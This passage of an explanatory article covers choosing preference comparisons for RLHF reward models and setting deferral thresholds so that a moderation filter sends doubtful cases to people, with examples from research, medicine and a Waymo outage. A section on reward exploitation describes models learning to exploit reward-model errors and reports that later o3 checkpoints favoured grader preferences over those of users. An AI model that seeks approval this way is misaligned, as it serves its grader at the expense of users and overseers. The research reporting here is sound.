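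Expected information gain takes account of the messages' content as well as the predicted choice. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply a version from classical statistics called D-optimal design. It scores a batch of pairs $C$ by

$$\det \sum_{i \in C} p_i (1 - p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the first answer in pair $i$ wins, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two answers' embeddings. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.01 when one answer has a 99% chance of winning. The determinant (det) is high when the differences point in many directions. For example, suppose the embeddings have two numbers, one for politeness and one for detail, and both pairs in a batch are even matches. If both pairs differ only in politeness, the score is zero. If one differs in politeness and the other in detail, it is 0.0625.

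This formula also shows why the most informative pairs often have a likely but not certain winner. If the answers differ in a single feature, and the reward equals that feature, the information from one comparison is the squared gap times $p(1-p)$. This is highest at a gap of about 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time. Comparing two nearly identical answers reveals almost nothing about what people value, even though the answers are evenly matched. An even match is more useful when the answers are very different. For example, if one is more polite and the other more detailed, comparing them reveals how people weigh politeness against detail.

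Some rules select promising answers instead, since the forum only needs to know which messages are good. Double Thompson sampling twice picks a reward model at random from the ensemble and takes the answer that model scores highest, then asks people to compare the two answers. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) maximise the expected value of an answer plus the information gained from feedback on it. A program can also choose who judges each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that pick the comparison and the annotator together.

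### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots to move and programs to play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, called them equal or said they couldn't compare them. Answers took three to five seconds on average. To select pairs of clips, the training system drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which its three reward models disagreed most about which clip people would choose.

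On eight robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task produced results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the task's real reward. Results on the games were more mixed, with 5,500 comparisons per game. The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

Christiano and colleagues compared choosing queries by disagreement with choosing them at random. A program that knew the real reward supplied the labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Choosing by disagreement gave worse results in some tasks, and Gleave and Irving estimate that it helped in about three-quarters of the tasks. Each result averages only three to five runs, so luck may explain some of the differences. Christiano and colleagues call disagreement a crude measure of uncertainty and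 would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be.

### Summaries and pretrained models

Gleave and Irving tried active learning on human comparisons of text summaries. An earlier project had collected about 100,000 such comparisons, which they estimate amounts to over four years of full-time work. Their reward models started from a pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of about 93,000 and revealed the human label for one of them, up to 4,096 labels.

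None of their three query rules did significantly better than random choice. The first picked the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, the second picked the one on which the ensemble disagreed most, and the third used Thompson sampling. They suspect that the first rule failed because it picked summaries that people also found equally good, so the labels were nearly random. The second rule should have avoided those pairs.

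To find out why it didn't help, they trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then measured how wrong an ensemble was about each pair and compared that with how much its members disagreed. The correlation was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, even though its members' disagreement was a weak guide to its errors.

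Their explanation is that all the members started from the same pretrained model and stayed too similar. If so, starting from a pretrained model makes active learning less effective, though it saves far more labels than active learning does. The experiment may also understate what active learning can do, since the program could only choose from existing pairs, not generate new ones.

### Results with newer language models

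Shen and colleagues compared eight methods of choosing pairs, using answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models supplied the labels, and a method did well if the reward model trained on its pairs ranked answers in the same order as the existing one. D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results, and it improved further with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. Comparing answers to different prompts usually reduced the number of labels needed, although a person would have to judge, for example, whether a good poem is better than a mediocre recipe.

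The largest reported saving is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt with a 9-billion-parameter model, then asked about the pair for which 100 reward models differed most in predicting which answer people would prefer. To keep the reward models varied, each one adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trained one. In one example, the rule selected "positive" and "Neutral", which give different answers to the question, rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

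With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a standard one that used 200,000. The tenfold reduction doesn't measure the effect of active learning alone, because the methods also differed in other ways. The standard method collected all its comparisons on answers from the original model, while the new one updated both the writing model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons and included a small change to the training signal that stopped performance from collapsing. A version with these improvements but random pairs also did much better than the standard method. Asghari and colleagues report a large further gain from choosing pairs by disagreement but give no number for it.

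They also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. The projection extends the standard method's curve from 200,000 comparisons to a billion. A reward model trained on human feedback simulated every choice and also judged the final answers. If the writing model had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, its measured performance would still have risen.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested query rules on answers from 30 language models of very different sizes. A language model acted as the judge. They used the chosen pairs both to train a new reward model and to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter writing model with DPO. These are the gains in benchmark scores over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

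| How the program chose the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Gain of the writing model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two promising answers (double Thompson sampling) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One promising answer and one poor one | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible reward gap | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
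| Best and worst answers, after judging all | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| A large model's answer over a small model's | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparisons worked worse than choosing at random for the writing model, and comparing two promising answers worked worse than random for both models. Melikidze and colleagues explain that two strong answers give DPO little contrast to learn from. With their two rules that favour a large gap between the two answers, the writing model needed only 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons to outperform 60,000 random ones, while the reward model needed about 40,000.

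The last row suggests that contrast mattered more than the judge's labels. That method assumes that a model with 32 billion parameters gives a better answer than one with 0.6 billion, and it produced the best writing model without any labels. But it did badly at training a reward model and at training writing models with two alternatives to DPO. The forum would not want to rely on it for judging moderation messages, since the moderators may not prefer the larger model's messages.

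*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also tested choosing pairs with large reward gaps but found no consistent benefit. The selection rule first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. Each round took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. The results may differ from those of Melikidze and colleagues because the model in training generated all the answers, so even the largest gaps were probably modest. Melikidze and colleagues' pool came from 30 models and contained both excellent and terrible answers.

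Among these experiments on language models, only Gleave and Irving's compared query rules using human judgements, and they found no benefit. The savings with simulated judges may not carry over to people, who, unlike simulators, get tired, misread messages and apply different standards from one another. Before adopting a complicated rule, a forum should try generating new answers with the latest model in each round and choosing the pairs at random.

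### Labels as protection against exploitation

Besides saving labels, choosing comparisons carefully can help keep the reward accurate during reinforcement learning. Training can push a model towards answers unlike any that people have compared, where the reward is mostly a guess. If the reward models disagree about those answers, labelling them could correct the reward before training exploits its errors.

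Oh and colleagues' experiments partly support this argument. With the weakest judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons against their starting versions while their scores on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Gemma-2B, a small model, lost 10 to 12 points on average under two of the judges when the pairs were random, but almost nothing when the rule chose them. The losses varied greatly between runs, and stronger models benefited much less from the rule.

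Disagreement can also help without any new labels. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes methods that subtract a penalty from uncertain rewards during training. If one message has a reward of 5 with an uncertainty of 3, and another has 4 with an uncertainty of 0.5, subtracting the uncertainty leaves 2 and 3.5, so training favours the second message.

Both uses require reward models that disagree where they are wrong. *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating reward models' uncertainty and found that none was consistently best, and that the choice of starting model mattered more. Methods that keep the underlying language model fixed worked much better when that model had already learned to predict human preferences. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

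An ensemble also can't reveal an error that comes from the labels. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which 60,000 comparisons produced a summariser that just copied the opening sentences of each article. That project's researchers blamed time pressure, since hurried annotators could treat copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Reward models trained on those choices would all overrate copying, so an ensemble of them would agree. More labels from the same annotators would make the error worse. *CoAct* (2026) mixes human comparisons with pairs that the model labels itself, which could spread shared errors in a similar way.

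Asking people about near-ties helps prevent exploitation of the reward model only in some cases. If the model gives gibberish and a good message the same reward, one human label exposes a serious mistake. If it gives the same reward to two messages that people also find equally good, the label is effectively random. The predicted gap is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Disagreement within an ensemble can, but only if some members don't overrate the gibberish.

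Random comparisons can catch exploitation that an ensemble misses, as long as they use the latest model's output. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, one message in 1,000 contains a flaw that the reward model overrates. Ten random messages then have a 1% chance of including it. If training makes the flaw appear in half of all messages, the chance rises to 99.9%. The forum could have moderators regularly compare random new messages with ones from an earlier version of the model. If the reward model predicts that the new messages will win 90% of the time but they win only 55%, it is overrating them, even if the ensemble agrees. A hundred comparisons are enough to detect a difference that large.

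A model that wins such comparisons may have learned what earns approval rather than what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a reinforcement learning run without safety training more often followed their grader's preferences when these conflicted with those of users or developers.

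## Sending doubtful cases to people during use

After training its filter, a forum still has to decide which comments the filter should handle without a moderator. With a deferral threshold of 98%, the filter acts on its own answer when its confidence is at least 98% and sends every other comment to a moderator. The idea predates modern machine learning, and *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* traces it to Chow's analysis of the trade-off between a classifier's errors and the cases it declines to classify.

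### The share handed over and the errors left

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. If the model decides $n_a$ of $n$ cases and gets $e$ of them wrong, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n_a}{n}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{e}{n_a}$$

Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers the risk, provided the model is right more often when it is more confident. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* gives a typical curve for a classifier of breast-cancer data that defers the cases with the highest entropy. The last two columns follow from the first two:

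| Coverage | Accuracy on the cases the model decides | Errors left per 1,000 cases | Share of the newly deferred cases that the model had wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.7% | 213 | |
| 70% | 88.6% | 80 | 44% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 31 | 25% |
| 30% | 96.2% | 11 | 10% |

The first 300 reviews prevent 133 errors, while the last 200 prevent only about 19. Whether preventing those 19 is worth 200 reviews depends on how serious an error is.

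### Setting the threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the chance that the model is wrong about a case, $c_e$ the cost of an error and $c_r$ the cost of a review. If reviewers are always right, accepting the model's answer costs $p\,c_e$ on average and deferring costs $c_r$. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, people should review every case with more than a 2% chance of error. At that ratio, the 200 reviews in the last row are easily worth their cost.

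In the earlier example of 100,000 comments, the forum's filter is wrong about 40% of the 2,000 doubtful comments and 0.5% of the 98,000 confident ones. Counting in units of one review, the costs are:

| Who decides | Reviews | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter decides everything | 0 | 1,290 | 64,500 |
| Moderators take the doubtful comments | 2,000 | 490 | 26,500 |
| Moderators take everything | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

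Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Aware Active Learning*, write the same rule as a confidence threshold:

$$\tau = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one, both compared with deferring. A right answer saves one review. A wrong one does as much harm as 50 reviews but also saves one, so the net loss is 49 reviews and the threshold is 49/50, or 98%. The formula assumes good calibration. If the filter is right only 95% of the time when its confidence is 98%, each answer at that level causes an average loss equal to 2.5 reviews, compared with one review for deferring to a moderator.

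Some mistakes can also do more harm than others. Suppose missing a threat is 50 times as bad as having a person review a comment, and wrongly removing a harmless comment is five times as bad. The filter should leave a comment up if its chance of being a threat is below 2%, remove it if the chance is above 80%, and send anything in between to a person. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes two thresholds of this kind as existing practice on large platforms.

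### Reviewers who make mistakes

If reviewers are wrong with probability $r$, a review removes only part of the risk, and deferring pays when

$$p > r + \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

If moderators are wrong 5% of the time, the 2% limit rises to 7%. On the forum's doubtful comments, they might well be wrong 30% of the time, in which case the 2,000 reviews would prevent 200 errors instead of 800, and the saving would fall from 38,000 to 8,000. Above a 38% error rate, deferring those comments to moderators would cost more than it saved.

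The forum has to measure $r$ on deferred comments, because moderators are probably more accurate on ordinary ones. In Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Sarah Verboom, who led a Dutch study of breast screening, says that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was less certain about. The forum should measure $r$ on the screen moderators use at work, since people who see the model's answer first tend to stay close to it.

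### Deferral in medicine

In Verboom's study, an AI system assessed a mammogram on its own when it was confident, and two radiologists read the rest. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that this would have cut the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the number of cancers found or women called back. According to Radiology Business' *‘Hybrid’ AI reading strategy cuts radiologists’ mammography workload by nearly 40%*, the data covered over 41,000 exams of almost 16,000 women between 2003 and 2018, including 332 cancers found at screening and 34 found between screenings. The researchers applied the strategy to old exams, so no radiologist worked under it, and 366 cancers are too few to rule out a small drop in detection.

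MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, tested AI support for radiologists in breast cancer screening. The AI sorted exams for reading by one radiologist or two, so a person still saw every exam. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives the results for 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for the usual two readers, and did 44% less reading. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The trial supports using AI to allocate reviewers' time, but it didn't test letting AI decide alone.

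*TRUST* (2026) cites a later analysis in which the trial's rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, was no worse than with two readers. Interval cancers can reveal mistakes in cases that nobody doubted at the time. Users' reports of threats that the filter left up could reveal such mistakes on a forum, though many users never report anything.

Deferral works less well when confidence is a poor predictor of errors. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight freely downloadable models that read both images and text whether a slice of a brain scan showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. The 3,888 slices came from 150 patients treated for brain tumours and 100 healthy volunteers. For the patients' slices, the researchers tried every possible threshold on each model's stated confidence, using the correct answers to choose the best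 one. No threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less for any model. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could decide 24% of these slices, and no other model more than 2.5%.

This is because confidence mostly reflected which answer the model gave. Across both groups, Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 97% when it answered "tumour" and about 91% when it answered "no tumour", whether or not the answer was right. For two of the models, accepting every "tumour" answer covered more of the patients' slices at a 20% error limit than any confidence threshold did. Temperature scaling can't help here because it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence.

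InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit on the healthy volunteers without deferring anything, because it rarely answered "tumour". For the same reason, it missed 58% of the patients' slices with marked abnormalities, a problem that testing only on healthy volunteers would have hidden. These results may not apply to stronger models. The labels are also imperfect, since they include changes caused by treatment and are based on several kinds of scan, while the models saw one slice from one scan.

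Accuracy can also conceal which errors remain. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a classifier on images of the digestive tract that differed in resolution from its training images. Deferring 75% of cases raised accuracy on the rest from 68% to 85%. Most of the gain came from normal images, on which accuracy rose to 98.5%. Even among its most confident answers, the classifier missed 39% of the abnormal images. When the researchers instead split the images at random between training and testing, the most confident quarter of answers were all correct.

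Rasool (2026), in *Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos*, sent a smaller part of the task to people. A model labelled facial expressions in 1,000 frames from 100 home videos, 50 of autistic children and 50 of children without autism. When its confidence was below a threshold or it gave no answer, vetted crowdworkers labelled the frame instead. A classifier then used these labels and other information to predict whether the child was autistic.

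At the highest threshold, 0.9, people labeled 59.7% of the frames. The classifier's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.54, barely better than guessing, for a version using only AI labels. Average sensitivity, the share of autistic children it identified, rose from 51% at a threshold of 0.1 to 66% at 0.9, but results didn't improve steadily in between.

With 50 autistic children, that rise amounts to seven or eight more correct answers. Rasool calls the findings exploratory and says that they neither isolate the effect of the human labels nor establish that the method can diagnose autism. Testing whether confidence was a good guide would also require replacing the same number of frames at random. Some of the gain may come from filling in frames where the AI gave no answer. The two groups were also the same size, whereas in screening most children would not be autistic.

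### When rulings become training data

If the forum trains its next filter on the moderators' rulings, the current filter determines which comments get a label. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which the data available for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve.

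On the forum, moderators label only the 2,000 doubtful comments, so the 490 comments that the filter confidently misclassified never enter the training data. The training data also overrepresent hard cases. Suppose 1% of all comments are threats, but 25% of those sent to moderators are. A filter trained only on the moderators' labels would give a comment with no useful clues a 25% chance of being a threat, when the true chance is 1%.

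*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a system can get stuck. Its program estimates how often a language model is right at each level of confidence, measured by how many of 20 answers agree. The program gets the correct answer only when it defers a question to an expert. One version uses the average accuracy so far as its estimate. If the model happens to get its first few questions at some level right, this version stops deferring questions at that level, so it gets no more labels there and cannot correct an estimate that is too high.

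The remedy is to use a cautious lower limit on accuracy instead of the average. If the model has been right on all $n$ reviewed questions at a level, the limit is

$$e^{-(\ln T + \ln \ln T)/n}$$

where $T$ is the number of questions the system expects to handle. With 100,000 questions, three right answers out of three give a limit of 1%, and 100 out of 100 give 87%. If a review costs a quarter as much as an error and experts answer at once, the program accepts answers only when the limit reaches 75%, which takes 49 right answers in a row.

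In simulations with 100,000 medical exam questions and a small Qwen model, using the average did worse than the best possible policy by the equivalent of about 2,240 wrong answers. The cautious version did worse than the best policy by only about 100. Treating the share of matching answers as the true chance of being right did worse by about 2,580, because the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. On school maths problems, where a smaller model's scores were nearly calibrated, trusting the scores directly worked better than the cautious version over the same number of questions.

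A program that abstains more often makes fewer errors but sends more cases to people. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study this trade-off for a program that sees the correct label only when it abstains. For any $\mu$ above 0 and up to 1, their methods make at most about $T^{\mu}$ mistakes over $T$ cases, and at most about $T^{1-\mu}$ more abstentions than the classifier that abstains least while making no mistakes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that could mean 100 mistakes and 100 extra abstentions over 10,000 cases, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 extra abstentions. They prove that no method can improve on these growth rates.

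The cautious program still stops collecting labels at a confidence level once it starts relying on the model there. Saketos and colleagues assume that accuracy at each level stays the same, so the program wouldn't detect a change if users adopted new slang that the filter misclassified with high confidence. Lykouris and Weng send some posts for review mainly because their labels would improve later decisions. They keep at most one such post waiting at a time, so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity. Their rule picks posts whose correct treatment is still uncertain, so a forum also needs to audit a random sample of the comments that the filter classifies with high confidence.

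Reusing the rulings also passes on reviewers' mistakes. In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) analyse a system in which the same people handle deferred cases and supply the training labels. In their example, each reviewer is always right about one group of cases and guesses on the other. If 80% of reviewers guess on group A and 20% guess on group B, a randomly chosen reviewer is right 60% of the time on A and 90% on B. They prove that training on such labels doesn't reduce this gap. They propose using what is already known about reviewers to match them to cases from the start. The forum could send comments in a particular slang to moderators who speak it.

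### Labels for a model that can defer

Moderators' rulings also differ from the labels that would most improve a filter with a deferral threshold. Uncertainty sampling concentrates on comments with confidence near 50%. If the threshold is 98%, raising the filter's confidence in such a comment from 55% to 70% still leaves the decision to a moderator. Labeling a comment with confidence near 98%, however, could move similar comments across the threshold.

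Sayin and colleagues tested this on four text-classification tasks. They measured a classifier's value by

$$V = (1 - \rho)\left(\alpha - k(1 - \alpha)\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of cases it defers and $\alpha$ its accuracy on the rest. Deferring everything has a value of 0, and answering everything correctly has a value of 1. Their query rule picks the samples whose confidence is closest to the deferral threshold. These are the results for tweets that the classifier had to sort into hate speech, offensive language and neither, with 30 labels per batch:

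| Query rule | Never defers ($k=0$) | Threshold 67% ($k=2$) | Threshold 80% ($k=4$) | Threshold 89% ($k=8$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Random | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Closest to the threshold | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Uncertainty sampling did better than random choice when the classifier had to label every case, but much worse when errors were heavily penalized. The pattern was similar on two of the other tasks. On the last, with 150 classes, uncertainty sampling and random choice both produced classifiers that deferred almost every case once errors were penalized, and choosing the samples with the most confident predictions worked best. These results came from a simple word-count classifier. With a pretrained text encoder, random choice still beat uncertainty sampling on the tweets at the highest threshold, but only by 0.45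 to 0.41.

A variant that considers only samples just below the threshold did slightly better in most cases. This is convenient for a forum, because moderators have already ruled on those comments. The forum could train on the rulings closest to the threshold and give less weight to those near 50%. None of these tests used a threshold as high as 98%, which may have few samples close to it.

### When reviewers have too much to do

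A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust to how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng cite figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers at Facebook in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer. Deferring 0.1% of them would give each reviewer 4,000 posts a month.

Suppose the forum's moderators can review 500 comments a day and the filter usually defers 450. If new slang raises that to 600, the backlog grows by 100 a day, and after ten days a newly deferred comment waits two days. If a review counts as one unit of loss and each day of waiting counts as two, deferring a comment now loses five units instead of one. With an error counted as 50 units, the filter should defer only comments with more than a 10% chance of error, rather than 2%. Each deferred comment may also delay later ones, so the best threshold is probably higher still.

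Saketos and colleagues calculate this full cost for every queue length. In one simulation, a question arrived in every round and experts finished a review in a fifth of the rounds. Under two rules that ignored the queue, it was full 41% to 56% of the time, and their extra cost was over 200 times that of the best rule that took the queue into account. When experts answered immediately, taking the queue into account made no difference.

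Adjusting the threshold limits the delay but lets more of the model's errors through. In another simulation, the model and experts together answered 77% of questions correctly with the slowest experts and 99% with the fastest. The experts in these simulations were always right, however long the queue. Real moderators may rush or tire as the queue grows, which would make deferral less useful when it is most needed.

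Overload has also occurred outside simulation, during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses, which added to congestion. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

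Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software fault in the cars. A single cause made many cars ask for help at once, so a team large enough for an average day could not keep up. Cars also blocked the road while they waited. Waymo then gave its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests. It also introduced a system for prioritising urgent problems.

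The outage shifted work to police and firefighters, who were never meant to be part of the system. City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied on them too much to move stalled cars. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders can't judge how large a spike the service could now handle. A forum can prepare for its own spikes by deciding in advance what happens to a comment while it waits for review. It might hide likely threats until a moderator is free, leave likely insults visible, and put the most dangerous comments at the front of the queue.
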